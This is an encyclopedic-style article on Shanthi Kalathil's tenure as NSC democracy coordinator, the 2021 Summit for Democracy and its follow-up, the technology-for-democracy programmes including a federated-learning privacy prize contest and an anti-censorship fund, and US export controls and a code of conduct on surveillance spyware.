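# Shanthi Kalathil at the White House: the Summit for Democracy and technology-for-democracy policy, 2021–2022

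## Kalathil's post and the first Summit for Democracy

Shanthi Kalathil (born 1972) is an American foreign policy analyst and former journalist. From January 2021 to February 2022 she was coordinator for democracy and human rights at the National Security Council (NSC), the White House body that coordinates foreign and security policy across US government departments. She held the rank of deputy assistant to the president and oversaw the organisation of the first Summit for Democracy, an online meeting of governments, activists and companies that President Joe Biden convened on 9–10 December 2021. She began her career in Hong Kong as a reporter for the Asian Wall Street Journal and covered the territory's return to China in 1997. In 2000 she joined the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, and she later worked for the US Agency for International Development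 and the World Bank. Just before joining the NSC, she directed a research centre at the National Endowment for Democracy, which passes US public money to democracy groups abroad. According to her biography at the University of Southern California, where she became a senior fellow in 2023, she also founded MDO Advisors, which advises on geopolitical risk.

### The argument she brought to office

Kalathil's early work questioned the common 1990s belief that the internet would weaken authoritarian governments wherever it spread. Ronald Reagan had predicted that the "David of the microchip" would bring down the "Goliath of totalitarianism". In *Open Networks, Closed Regimes*, Kalathil and Boas (2003) checked that belief against eight countries: China, Cuba, Singapore, Vietnam, Burma, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Egypt. They looked at how political, economic and social groups in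 each country used the internet, and what political effects this had.

Some uses of the internet gave governments trouble and might contribute to political change later, while others reinforced the people in power. Some leaders were promoting an internet that served the state's aims. In its summary of the findings, the Carnegie Endowment (2003), which published the book, stressed that the internet was especially unlikely to threaten rulers who had run its development from the beginning. Christopher Hughes of the London School of Economics, who reviewed the book, thought its coverage of China was too limited.

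Before she joined the White House, while she was at the National Endowment for Democracy, Kalathil said in DSilva's interview *Shanthi Kalathil* that many authoritarian countries had gone beyond managing technology's political effects at home and were using it for geopolitical goals abroad. *The Evolution of Authoritarian Digital Influence* (Kalathil, 2020), an article in the US National Defense University's journal PRISM, uses the term "digital influence operations" for online activity by which authoritarian governments manipulate, censor and degrade information in other countries for strategic ends. It cites other researchers' evidence that Twitter had taken down 88,000 accounts managed by a Saudi marketing company, and that in Italy, during two weeks of March 2020, bots produced nearly half of the tweets with a hashtag meaning "Go China, go Italy". Kalathil considered China's effort the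 broadest because it extended to the internet's infrastructure, technical standards and governance.

The article documents messaging better than it documents the effect of that messaging, as Kalathil admitted. Researchers could trace how far a message travelled but had few ways to show that it changed anyone's mind. Her best evidence was a correlation in Serbia, where, after heavy Chinese messaging, four in ten people believed that China was the country's biggest donor, though it was the EU.

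The last part of the article is the most relevant to the job she took three months later. US policy, she wrote, treated support for free media and political rights as one category and cyber threats as another, and foreign influence operations fit neither category. She doubted that any single remedy would be enough. Technology companies could remove fake accounts, but pressing them to police content might chill legitimate speech. Fact-checking did little against true information stripped of its context. She wanted governments to work with news media, technology companies, universities and cultural bodies, which she compared to "critical infrastructure" for information.

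### What an NSC coordinator controls

The NSC staff runs almost no programmes of its own. A coordinator brings the departments together, works out a common policy with them, takes disputes to more senior officials and tracks what each department has promised. The State Department conducts the diplomacy, USAID and other agencies spend the aid money, and the Commerce Department handles most export licences for sensitive technology. When a reporter asked during the White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials on Day One* (2021) how much of a new fund for journalists would go to Mexico, an official answered that the grant-making departments and agencies would decide.

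A coordinator's authority depends on the person and the president. According to Fortune (2021), Kurt Campbell, the "Indo-Pacific coordinator" on the same NSC, was to report directly to the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, with broad power to integrate China policy across the government. There is no equally detailed public description of Kalathil's mandate. Axios' *Biden's whole-of-National Security Council strategy* listed her team among those that would work on China alongside Campbell's. Senior directors headed the other four teams on that list, while she was a coordinator.

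USC credits Kalathil with setting up a new directorate, the NSC's term for a policy team. An earlier NSC already had a Multilateral Affairs and Human Rights directorate, where Adam Keith worked during his State Department career, according to his Just Security profile, *Adam Keith*. The new directorate seems to have differed in giving democracy and human rights a team to themselves.

Kalathil shared the work with Rob Berschinski, the senior director for democracy and human rights, who had handled human rights on Barack Obama's NSC. Human Rights First, his previous employer, announced in *Senior VP of Policy Rob Berschinski Joins Biden Administration* that he would oversee the NSC office for human rights, democratic norms and the fight against corruption. According to Harvard Kennedy School's *Rob Berschinski*, he "organized and implemented" the 2021 and 2023 summits and led the development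 of the first US Strategy on Countering Corruption. Kalathil's biography says she oversaw the first summit and the same strategy. Both accounts can be true if she supervised and he ran the daily work. Their ranks suggest this, since she was a deputy assistant to the president and he was a special assistant, which is a lower rank, but neither biography shows who decided what.

The administration launched the anti-corruption strategy on 6 December 2021, three days before the summit. Brookings' *Advancing Summit for Democracy commitments* (2024) reports that the US pledge to carry it out included a register of companies' real owners and earned top marks for ambition from reviewers at the Open Government Partnership (OGP). Governments and civil society groups use the OGP to agree on reforms and monitor them. The register opened in January 2024, and in March 2025 the Treasury exempted US companies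 from it.

Kalathil held the post for about thirteen months. The magazine Foreign Policy reported on 9 February 2022 that she was leaving, two months after the summit and early in the period when governments were supposed to act on their pledges.

Few public statements by her from those months are on record. Forum 2000's *Shanthi Kalathil*, a conference speaker page, lists her NSC title but no remarks. Unnamed "senior administration officials" briefed reporters on the summit. Jon Finer, the principal deputy national security adviser, gave the public preview for foreign ambassadors, according to the Meridian International Center's *Days Before Summit for Democracy, Principal Deputy NSA Jon Finer Briefs Chiefs* (2021). NSC staff below the top often work out of public view. Her earlier writing is therefore the main evidence of what she thought, and nobody can safely attribute a line from the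 anonymous briefings to her.

### The summit and the Year of Action

Biden had promised the summit during his 2020 campaign and wanted to hold it in his first year. The pandemic ruled out a large in-person gathering, so the organisers planned an online meeting in December 2021 and a second meeting about a year later, to be held in person if public health allowed. The summit had three themes: strengthening democracy and defending against authoritarianism, fighting corruption, and promoting respect for human rights.

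Supporting events for mayors, legislators, unions and companies took place in the days before the summit. On 9 December Biden and Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, chaired closed sessions for heads of government. Leaders then joined people who held no office on open panels, while a separate video channel carried national statements. The White House record of the speakers includes the Hong Kong activist Nathan Law, the Belarusian opposition leader Sviatlana Tsikhanouskaya and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. One panel discussed digital authoritarianism (governments' use of digital technology to watch, censor, manipulate or repress people), the subject closest to Kalathil's writing. At the opening, Biden announced the Presidential Initiative for Democratic Renewal, a US package of policies and foreign aid with planned funding of up to $424.4 million.

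The summit produced no joint declaration. An official on the day-one call described the meeting as the start of further work and said that a joint document might follow the second summit. Instead, each government announced its own pledges, which it was to carry out during a "Year of Action". To help governments do this, USAID's administrator, Samantha Power, proposed "democracy cohorts", groups of countries with similar pledges that could work with funders and technical experts. In practice, one or more governments led each cohort together with civil society organisations. Brookings counts 16 cohorts by February 2023, on subjects such as financial transparency and young people's participation in politics. Some drafted model pledges for governments to adopt, and others published joint statements or held side meetings at larger conferences.

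Published figures for the summit vary, mostly because they count different things. The United States invited about 110 governments. *Unpacking the Summit for Democracy Commitments* (Keutgen, Silva Leander and Neven, 2022), a study for the intergovernmental institute International IDEA, puts attendance at 98 countries. The White House reported statements from leaders of 100 governments, and the difference of two may be due to how each list treats guests such as Taiwan. The White House's figure of more than 275 participants also includes activists, mayors, members of parliament, business and labour leaders and international bodies.

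The commitments are harder to count. Keutgen and colleagues found 59 written submissions, each of which could contain dozens of commitments. A later White House fact sheet, reproduced in Accountability Lab's *Fact Sheet*, gives "nearly 750" commitments, while Open Government Partnership (2023) gives nearly 900 from more than 50 governments. Neither total is firm, because there was no agreed rule for separating one commitment from the next.

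### Objections and replies

The guest list drew complaints before the summit opened. It included Angola, Iraq and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, all of which the watchdog Freedom House rated "not free". It also included the Philippines under Rodrigo Duterte, whose killings of drug suspects the International Criminal Court was investigating. John Keane, a political scientist at the University of Sydney, called the list cynical. China objected to Taiwan's invitation and published a white paper presenting its own system as a democracy.

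A State Department under secretary replied, according to the Indian news agency ANI, that the administration had wanted broad geographic representation and governments ready to work on the three themes. Reporters also pressed officials about Brazil's president, Jair Bolsonaro, who was already alleging fraud in an election still a year away. Officials answered, in the White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials on the Summit for Democracy* (2021), that democracy involves more than one leader or party and that the organisers had invited whole societies. That answer fits Brazil, where voters removed Bolsonaro the next year, much better than Angola, where one party has governed since independence in 1975.

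Keutgen and colleagues made nearly the opposite complaint, noting that the invited countries held only 52 per cent of the world's population and that many declining democracies either stayed away or sent nothing in writing. European countries supplied 58 per cent of the written submissions. A summit cannot easily satisfy both sets of critics, because a stricter list would have left out more of the countries where democracy was in trouble. Human Rights Watch (2022) focused on consistency, pointing out that days after the summit the administration invited autocratic leaders from Vietnam, Laos, Cambodia and Thailand to a meeting with the United States.

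Follow-up was the more serious weakness. The pledges were voluntary, and governments faced no penalty for breaking them. When a reporter asked about accountability, officials said they expected civil society to hold governments to their word and pointed to existing review systems such as the Open Government Partnership and the UN's periodic review of each country's human rights record. That approach could work only if the pledges were public and specific. Keutgen and colleagues found that only six of the countries that made written pledges published them on their own government websites. About a fifth of the pledges named no specific, measurable activity, according to Open Government Partnership (2022), and 15 per cent described things the government had already done. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, credited the summit with sounding the alarm about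 democratic decline but found that only the United States had announced significant new policies and money (reprinted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Civil society experts react to the 2021 Summit for Democracy*, 2021).

OGP's 2023 study comes closest to measuring follow-through. It covered 713 written pledges from 43 member countries and looked for evidence of implementation in governments' written self-assessments and leaders' speeches at the second summit. It counted only checkable evidence, such as Australia's report that it had joined a named election-integrity network, and excluded claims like Albania's that it had "continued judiciary reform". By May 2023 it had found such evidence for 117 pledges, or 16 per cent, and 25 of the 43 countries had reported nothing verifiable.

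This figure doesn't measure how many pledges governments kept, because a government can carry out a promise without reporting it, and none of the self-assessments offered evidence of results, as opposed to activities. OGP also had a stake, since its proposed remedy was to move the pledges into its own action plans. Among countries that had written a new plan since the summit, governments had done that with roughly one in ten pledges. Still, the organisers had relied on public scrutiny to enforce the pledges, and most governments gave the public too little information for that.

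The Global Democracy Coalition's *GDC Pledges Report 2024* gives a much higher completion rate of 85 per cent, but it covers pledges by the coalition's own partner organisations and leaves out seven for which no update arrived. No study appears to have established how many of the governments' pledges were kept.

There are individual successes. In 2023, Canada passed a law to create a federal register of companies' real owners, as it had pledged. Slovakia promised better ownership data, and OGP's reviewers praised its ambition, though the government later moved to abolish the special prosecutor's office that handled corruption. Brookings, whose authors helped lead the summit's financial transparency cohort, presents both cases as progress, with that caution about Slovakia. Both countries had also put their promises into OGP plans, so it is hard to say how much the summit itself contributed.

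Critics also asked what standing the United States had to host such a meeting, eleven months after a crowd stormed the Capitol to stop Congress from certifying Biden's election. Officials had conceded much of this in advance and spoken of "humility". Biden used his opening remarks to urge Congress to pass voting rights bills, which the Senate blocked the following month. OGP's analysts later noted that the US progress report gave disproportionate space to pledges about other countries and passed over many of the domestic ones, even though the United States had promised to begin at home.

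### The later summits and the records

The second summit took place in March 2023, some months later than planned, with Costa Rica, the Netherlands, South Korea and Zambia as co-hosts. Russia had invaded Ukraine two weeks after the news of Kalathil's departure, and Keutgen and colleagues thought the 2021 pledges, which barely touched on security, would have been very different if the invasion had come first. South Korea hosted the third summit in Seoul in March 2024 under President Yoon Suk Yeol. Yoon declared martial law that December, and the Constitutional Court removed him from office in April 2025.

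There is no sign of a fourth summit. When a reporter asked in December 2021 whether the summit process would continue under a new administration, an official said there were no firm plans to make it permanent. The NSC directorate continued after Kalathil left. Just Security lists Kelly L. Razzouk as a later senior director for democracy and human rights under Biden. The Trump administration cut the NSC staff heavily in May 2025, and it is unclear whether any separate democracy team remains.

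The NSC papers that could show who did what are still closed. A federal appeals court ruled in 1996 that the NSC is not an agency under the Freedom of Information Act, so its files come under the Presidential Records Act. That law opens a president's records to public requests five years after the administration ends, which for Biden is 20 January 2030. A departing president can restrict some categories, including classified material and confidential advice, for up to twelve years, in this case until January 2037. Anyone can now request the records that the State Department, USAID and the Commerce Department created for the summit, because those are agency records.

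## The technology programme in the Presidential Initiative for Democratic Renewal

The package Biden announced at the summit covered five areas: free and independent media, the fight against corruption, support for democratic reformers, technology for democracy, and free elections. Two rapid-response funds spanned all five. The White House (2021) said that the United States planned to provide "up to" $424.4 million over the coming year, "subject to the availability of appropriations", which meant that agencies could spend only what Congress gave them.

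Almost every aid programme in the announcement has its own funding ceiling, and the headline figure is the sum of these ceilings, $424.45 million.

| Area | Ceiling ($ million) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic reformers | 186.5 | 43.9% |
| Corruption | 77.4 | 18.2% |
| Rapid-response funds | 65.0 | 15.3% |
| Media | 47.5 | 11.2% |
| Technology | 28.05 | 6.6% |
| Elections | 20.0 | 4.7% |

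The technology funding consisted of $20.3 million for digital democracy programmes at the aid agency USAID, $3.75 million for prize competitions and $4 million for anti-censorship software. A single workers' rights programme, at up to $122 million, was more than four times as large as all three combined.

The same area included a promise to strengthen the Freedom Online Coalition and a new initiative on export controls. Diplomacy and regulation of this kind mostly take officials' time, and some digital work was listed under other headings, such as security training for journalists and cybersecurity for elections, so the small sum doesn't mean the administration cared little about technology. It does show that the technology agenda relied much more on persuading other governments than on aid.

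No source credits Kalathil by name with any item in the technology area. She oversaw the summit where Biden launched the package, so she probably contributed to it, but the announcement lists agencies rather than people.

### The coalition and the aid programmes

The Freedom Online Coalition is a group of governments that work together to support human rights online. In 2021, the United States promised to recruit more members and make the group's diplomacy more active. In January 2023, about a year after Kalathil's departure, the United States took the chair for the first time in the coalition's twelve-year history. That March, the White House reported that the coalition had 36 members and was adopting a "troika" system, in which the past, present and future chairs lead together. The members had also agreed on principles for their own use of surveillance technology, and eight other governments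 endorsed these principles at the second summit.

USAID's programmes were the largest and vaguest technology item. They were meant to help governments write democratic principles into their rules on technology, and to help companies, engineers and civil society press for this. By March 2023 USAID had pilots in Serbia and Zambia and was setting up six more programmes in Africa, Asia, Europe and Latin America. The White House cited no results from the two pilots.

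### Can a technology favour democracies?

The prize competitions were called the International Grand Challenges on Democracy-Affirming Technologies. Three American bodies were to fund them with foreign partners: the National Science Foundation, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Open Technology Fund, a nonprofit that supports anti-censorship tools with US public money. The aim was to encourage technologies that "asymmetrically advantage democratic values and governance".

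Software can favour democracies even though autocrats can copy and use it just as easily. For example, software that evades censorship takes some control away from a government that blocks websites, but very little from one that blocks nothing.

Other tools are harder to classify. Engler (2023), in *Eight Takeaways on Tech from the Summit for Democracy*, reports that participants at the second summit cited the Starlink satellite terminals that people were smuggling into Iran as an example. But Lillian Nalwoga, writing in Steve Feldstein's collection *Digital Democracy in a Divided Global Landscape* (2025), describes how satellite internet arrived in Bangladesh along with legal powers to monitor users and shut the service down. Whether the equipment undermines or aids censorship can therefore depend on whether people smuggle it in or the state licenses it. Engler called "democracy affirming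 technologies" a "nebulous neologism" for tools that advance some democratic values, which seems fair.

### The privacy contest

The best-documented competition was a pair of parallel US and British contests on privacy-enhancing technologies, which let organisations analyse sensitive data without exposing it. The entrants worked on federated learning, a way for several organisations to train one AI model without pooling their records. In its simplest form it works like this:

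1. A coordinator sends each organisation the same starting model, which is in essence a large set of adjustable numbers.
2. Each organisation trains its copy on its own records, on its own computers.
3. It sends back the changes to the numbers and keeps the records.
4. The coordinator averages the changes, sends out the improved model and starts again.

Private information can still leak in two ways. Someone who sees the changes can sometimes work out which records produced them, and the finished model may have memorised details about individuals. Entrants had to prevent both. For the first, they mostly used encryption that lets computers calculate with data they cannot read. For the second, they used differential privacy, which adds enough random noise during training that the model comes out nearly the same whether or not it includes any one person's record.

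According to NIST's *US-UK PETs Prize Challenge*, teams could attempt either or both of two problems. One was to spot suspicious international payments, using artificial data from Swift, the company that carries payment messages between banks. The other was to forecast each person's risk of infection in a pandemic, using an artificial population built at the University of Virginia. NSF's *Winners Announced in First Phase of U.S.-UK Privacy-Enhancing Technologies Prize Challenges* reports that the organisers received 76 entries for the first round and gave prizes to 12 papers. Teams then built working prototypes, and independent "red teams" tried to extract the private data from them.

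In the payments problem, the parties hold different facts about the same transaction, so simple averaging does not suit it. The payment network sees the transfer, while the bank knows whether it has flagged the account as abnormal. Visa Research, which won a special prize, had the network calculate two updates to the model, one assuming the account was flagged and one assuming it was normal. A cryptographic procedure then selected the right update without revealing the flag to the network, and a third party added the noise.

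A Rutgers University team won the US payments track and a Carnegie Mellon team won the pandemic track, each receiving $100,000. In the British contest, the University of Cambridge shared first place with STARLIT, a team from the company Privitar, University College London and Cardiff University. The US prizes totalled $675,000, excluding the cost of running the contest. That was 18 per cent of the $3.75 million ceiling for the Grand Challenges.

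ETH Zurich's team, which won the US red-team prize, reported attacks that revealed the banks' account flags with near-perfect accuracy. It also found that the pandemic models had "little utility" and did no better than models that organisations could train alone with more privacy. This is the team's own summary, and red teams win by finding faults. Still, organisations have no reason to build a shared model if a local one does just as well. The payments track looks more promising, since the Rutgers team reported that its system performed about as well as a model trained on pooled data.

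Six of the seven prize-winning US development teams published their code. In its account of the contest, last updated in August 2025, NIST names no bank or health agency that has adopted any of the systems.

Nothing in these designs favours a democracy. A government could train the same kind of model to flag donations to an opposition party, because the encryption protects the banks' records but does not limit what the model looks for. A better argument for linking the technique to democracy is that a state bound by privacy law may be unable to do the analysis without it, while a state that can seize everyone's records has little use for it. Arati Prabhakar, Biden's science adviser, made a similar case when the White House (2023) announced the winners, calling these technologies the only way to use such data while protecting people's privacy.

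The White House's 2023 progress report listed one other completed challenge, Tech4Democracy, a competition for start-ups that IE University ran with the State Department. People were already using the database of one featured company, Atlos, to document human rights abuses in Ukraine. None of the listed challenges was on AI for an open internet, a topic the 2021 announcement had suggested. The Open Technology Fund separately paid for such work. *Renewing Support for the Open Technology Fund* (Hogg, 2026) cites projects from 2024 that used generative AI to detect and evade censorship.

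### The anti-censorship fund

The Multilateral Surge and Sustain Fund for Anti-Censorship Technology was initially capped at $4 million but soon exceeded that amount. Tools such as Psiphon and Lantern let people reach blocked websites by routing their traffic through unblocked servers. Each additional user raises the operators' costs, and when money runs short they have to slow the service or limit its use. The fund was meant to pay for both ordinary use and sudden surges in demand.

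The State Department eventually contributed $17.7 million, according to the Open Technology Fund's *OTF increases funding for circumvention tools to support 46 million monthly users*. The nonprofit, which runs the fund, supported tools with 9 million monthly users in 2021 and 40 million by 2024, when the cost was about seven cents per user per month. At that price, 40 million users cost $2.8 million a month. The State Department's contribution would last about six months, so other funding must have covered much of the cost.

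Some of the growth would have happened anyway, because China, Iran and Russia were tightening their controls and more people were looking for ways around them. But without the funding, the operators would have had to turn many of those people away. User numbers also don't measure the political effect of access. Even so, this item had one of the smallest budgets and the clearest practical result of the technology items.

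### Early verdicts and the 2023 account

Most of the specialists who responded in Just Security's *Biden's 'Initiative for Democratic Renewal'* (2021) welcomed the package, with reservations. Elizabeth Andersen of the World Justice Project asked whether the $424.4 million was new money. The administration had not said whether it was in addition to the approximately $2.4 billion the United States already spent each year on aid for democracy, rights and governance. Anders Åslund, a former Swedish diplomat, called the announcement the worst document of the week, "piecemeal rather than principled", and complained that it neglected work with other countries. This complaint applies less to the technology area than to the rest, since the coalition, the export initiative and the anti-censorship fund all involved foreign partners.

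Frances Brown, who had worked on the NSC, thought the attention to technology "long overdue". She worried that aid programmes would achieve little unless the United States also used its diplomatic and economic leverage on the governments concerned. Christopher Walker of the National Endowment for Democracy, Kalathil's previous employer, was the most enthusiastic about democracy-affirming technology. He argued that if democracies did not start a "race to the top", China and other repressive governments certainly wouldn't.

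At the second summit, in March 2023, the White House announced up to $690 million more for the initiative through fiscal year 2024, again subject to congressional approval. The announcement did not answer Andersen's question, because both figures were planned amounts rather than what agencies had spent. Engler judged the technology work "far more than window dressing". He also noted that no Republicans appeared on the summit stage, which was a weakness because the programme needed funding every year and would need the next president's support.

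### The idea at the German Marshall Fund

The language of democracy-affirming technology moved from government to the German Marshall Fund (GMF), a policy organisation that works on relations between the United States and Europe. GMF's Alliance for Securing Democracy (2024) announced two projects, funded by a total of $1 million from the Rockefeller Foundation. Kalathil, by then a visiting senior fellow, led one of them. She was to build lasting contacts between civil society groups and policymakers in different democracies, so that they could share what they had learned about resisting foreign interference. Hers was not an AI project, and it followed from her 2020 proposal that governments work with outside groups. The announcement gave the network's aims, but it is unclear what the network went on to produce.

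Lindsay Gorman, GMF's senior fellow for emerging technologies, led the AI project. It encouraged newsrooms to adopt tools that show where an image or video came from, starting with Mexico's elections in June 2024. GMF also held a hackathon, where one team built a prototype that used facial recognition to search the internet for deepfakes of its user.

The German Marshall Fund's *Democratic by Design*, which reports on this work, defines democracy-affirming technologies as those "intentionally designed to protect and promote democratic values". This is more modest than the White House's claim because it concerns what the designers intend, without implying that democracies will gain more than autocracies.

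### What survived the cuts of 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the Trump administration dismantled USAID and folded its operations into the State Department. The digital democracy programmes lost the agency that ran them, and it is unclear whether any of the eight continued in another form. In April Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced a reorganisation of the department. Human Rights Watch's *US* (2025) quotes him calling its human rights bureau "a platform for left-wing activists". *The US Just Logged Off from Internet Freedom* (Komaitis, 2025) reports that by July the department had dismissed more than 1,350 employees and the bureau's main internet freedom programme was gone.

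US membership of the Freedom Online Coalition ended the next winter. On 7 January 2026 Trump ordered the country's withdrawal from 66 international organisations, including the coalition and International IDEA, which had published the early study of the summit's pledges. The White House said in *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026) that the organisations "no longer serve American interests". Rubio, quoted in TechRadar's *Americans should be concerned*, said they had become "dominated by progressive ideology". The Freedom Online Coalition (2026) received formal notice on 10 February and said that the United States could come back. The coalition, for which the United States had promised a recruitment drive in 2021, had by then grown to more than 40 governments.

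The Open Technology Fund survived because Congress had given it a legal mandate and set aside money for it. Its grant came through the US Agency for Global Media, which oversees the government's foreign broadcasters. Kari Lake, who headed the agency, ended the grant on 15 March 2025, and the nonprofit sued five days later. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Open Technology Fund v. Lake*, the agency withdrew the termination just before a hearing, then withheld the payments for April, May and June. Judge Royce Lamberth twice ordered it to pay. On 26 March 2026 he ruled that withholding the money was unlawful, and Bloomberg Government's *Open Technology Prevails in Dispute With US Media Agency* (2026) put the sum due at $43.5 million. By late July the nonprofit had received its full 2025 appropriation.

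The Open Technology Fund's win in court did not give it money quickly enough for an emergency. Iran's government imposed a near-total communications blackout on 8 January 2026, during mass protests. Demand for the virtual private networks that evade its censorship rose from 7.5 million to 25 million users, according to TechRadar's *Millions of Iranians could lose access to VPNs 'as of next week'*, and the Open Technology Fund warned that it needed another $10 million to keep up. The 2021 fund was supposed to cover surges like this. In the letter *Internet Freedom in Iran* (U.S. Senate, 2026), members of Congress urged Rubio to provide resources quickly. It is unclear whether the $10 million arrived.

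Congress set aside $40.5 million for the Open Technology Fund for fiscal year 2026, about 7 per cent less than the sum at stake in court. Total funding in the foreign affairs bill fell by 16 per cent, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *National Security, Department of State, and Related Programs Appropriations Act, 2026*. Citizen Lab's *Call for Applications* (2026) shows that the fund was still offering research fellowships that September. For 2027 the administration proposed moving the broadcasting agency's work into a State Department account. The secretary could use that account to fund any existing recipient or none. Hogg, who supports the reorganisation, asked Congress to guarantee the Open Technology Fund at least $60 million.

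## Export controls on surveillance technology

The anti-censorship fund helped people get past controls their governments had already imposed, while the administration's export policy aimed to keep some of the tools of control from those governments.

Its main concern was intrusion software, which gives its operator secret access to someone else's phone or computer. The operator of one such product, Predator, can see everything that happens on a phone and switch on its microphone and camera, according to The Record's *Treasury removes sanctions for three executives tied to spyware maker Intellexa*. Police can use such access lawfully, for example against drug traffickers, but governments have also used it against journalists, lawyers and political opponents. Polish prosecutors said in December 2026 that they had charged nine people over the use of Pegasus, which is made by the Israeli company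 NSO Group. The targets named by the Polish government include the current deputy prime minister and members of Prime Minister Donald Tusk's family, according to Starks (2026), *Polish prime minister Donald Tusk alleges NSO Group access to eavesdropping*.

### How licences and the Entity List restrict trade

Governments publish lists of products that companies need a licence to export, and officials can refuse to grant one. Many governments base their lists on the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members agree on which weapons and dual-use goods (those with both legitimate and harmful uses) to control. The arrangement and the EU have added five categories of cyber-surveillance tool to their control lists since 2013, according to SIPRI (2024), a peace research institute in Stockholm.

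The United States also controls exports of police equipment such as stun guns and batons, and it added water cannons in 2020. Thea Kendler, who ran export licensing at the Commerce Department, said in *Remarks as Prepared for Delivery by Assistant Secretary for Export Administration* (2023) that officials check every licence application for human rights risks, whatever the product. As early as 1985, the United States restricted sales of certain computers to South African agencies that were enforcing apartheid.

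The Entity List restricts exports to specific foreign companies, government bodies and individuals. Suppliers need a licence to send them US goods, software or technology, often including items that anyone else could buy freely. The restriction applies even if the listed party is only the middleman or the financier. For NSO Group, the Commerce Department added a "presumption of denial", according to Techdirt's *Israeli Malware Merchants NSO Group, Candiru Added To Commerce Department Export Blacklist* (2021). An American firm that wanted to sell NSO an ordinary server would have to apply for a licence and should expect a refusal.

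The US listing can make Pegasus harder to build and maintain, but it does not cover NSO's own sales. NSO develops Pegasus in Israel and exports it with Israeli permission, so the listing cannot block a sale to a foreign police force. It also does not stop Americans from investing in the company.

Commerce started the Entity List in 1997, mainly to restrict exports to buyers who might help spread weapons of mass destruction, and later widened the grounds for listing to include broader US foreign policy interests, according to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. and International Partners Adopt New Code of Conduct for Export Controls* (2023). Listing decisions are political as well as legal. An interagency panel approved adding more than 100 Chinese firms, including the AI company DeepSeek, but the Trump administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to Stan's *US holds off blacklisting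 DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (2026).

### The American steps of 2021

In July 2021 Commerce listed Chinese entities that it accused of enabling abuses against Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. This continued a practice begun in 2019, during Trump's first term. Commerce also listed companies and ministries controlled by Burma's military after the coup there.

In October 2021 the Commerce Department issued an interim final rule on exports of hacking tools, though it could still revise the rule after public comment. Nextgov's *U.S. Announces Work Toward Non-Binding Agreement on Surveillance Tech* reports that the rule brought the United States into line with the other Wassenaar members, eight years after the group first added such tools to its shared control list.

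In the best-known step, Commerce put four companies on the Entity List in early November. According to the White House, the Israeli companies NSO Group and Candiru had supplied spyware that foreign governments used against officials, journalists, activists and embassy workers. Commerce accused Positive Technologies of Russia and Computer Security Initiative Consultancy (COSEINC) of Singapore of trafficking in tools for breaking into computer systems.

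NSO said it was "dismayed" and argued that its products served US interests by preventing terrorism and crime, according to OCCRP's *U.S. Blacklists Pegasus Spyware Producer* (2021). Amnesty International USA welcomed the listing but wanted a worldwide moratorium on the sale and use of such technology. Nextgov wrote that listing the four companies "just scratches the surface". It cited research in which the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, concluded that two other firms, Cellebrite of Israel and MSAB of Sweden, had marketed their products to Russia. Both were approved suppliers to the US government at the time. The think tank later mapped the wider market in *Mythical Beasts and where to find them* (Messieh, 2024), finding 435 connected entities in 42 countries.

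### The initiative and its code of conduct

On 10 December 2021, the second day of the summit, the United States, Australia, Denmark and Norway launched the Export Controls and Human Rights Initiative as part of the Presidential Initiative for Democratic Renewal. They promised to spend the Year of Action writing a voluntary code on how governments should weigh human rights when licensing exports. Canada, France, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom supported the project without joining the founders' statement. An unnamed NSC spokesperson told Nextgov that the supporters were "no less committed to partnership and dialogue".

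Neither the White House announcement nor the Commerce Department's release on the finished code mentions Kalathil. Her post covered human rights, so she may well have worked on the initiative, but no public document credits her with the idea or the negotiations. Nor does any credit her with the 2021 listings, which were formally Commerce's decisions. The governments published the code on 30 March 2023, more than a year after she left.

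The full text is in DFAT's *Code of Conduct for Enhancing Export Controls of Goods and Technology*, a page on the website of Australia's foreign ministry. Subscribing governments promise to:

- try to keep their laws and enforcement up to date, so that they can control dual-use exports to customers who could use them for serious human rights abuses;
- consult companies, researchers and civil society, including vulnerable groups;
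- tell one another about new threats and risks;
- share and apply good licensing practice, seek assurances from buyers against misuse and resale, and require enough information to judge the risk;
- encourage companies to check for human rights risks in line with United Nations principles;
- help other states to do the same and encourage them to join.

They also agreed to meet every year unless they decided otherwise, to name national contact points and to discuss human rights concerns about licence applications.

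Sources differ on whether 24 or 25 governments subscribed to the code of conduct, and the difference is Costa Rica. The Commerce Department's release, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden Administration and International Partners Release Export Controls and Human Rights Initiative* (2023), lists 23 governments besides the United States. Export Compliance Daily's *US Issues New Export Control Code of Conduct, Export Guidance* (2023) and the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg list the same governments plus Costa Rica. SIPRI also counts 25. It is unclear why Commerce left Costa Rica out, but the longer list is probably right because Costa Rica co-hosted the second Summit for Democracy.

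### A licence application under the code

Suppose a company in a subscribing state wants to sell phone-hacking software to another country's interior ministry. The ministry says it will use the software against drug gangs. Journalists in that country have recently found similar software on their phones.

The code of conduct doesn't add any products to the exporting state's control list, because the government has only promised to "make efforts" to keep its rules up to date. Companies already needed a licence to export products on that list before the code existed.

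Applications should now contain more information. Commerce's guidance, published the same week as the code, shows how one government understood this. Applicants must include all facts relevant to human rights concerns and may not "self-blind" by ignoring what they learn in the normal course of business. A company that knew about the journalists would therefore have to report it.

The licensing officer can also ask other subscribing governments what they know about the ministry. One of them may have refused a similar sale the year before, but it doesn't have to say so, since the exchange of information is voluntary. The officer should then seek an assurance that the ministry will not misuse the software or pass it on, though the code provides no way to check whether the ministry complies.

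Each government still decides for itself whether to approve a sale. The code does not define an "unacceptable risk" of human rights violations, so one government could refuse because of the journalists while another accepted the ministry's assurance and approved the sale. Both could say they had followed the code, and the first government's refusal would not oblige the second to refuse.

### How much the code could change

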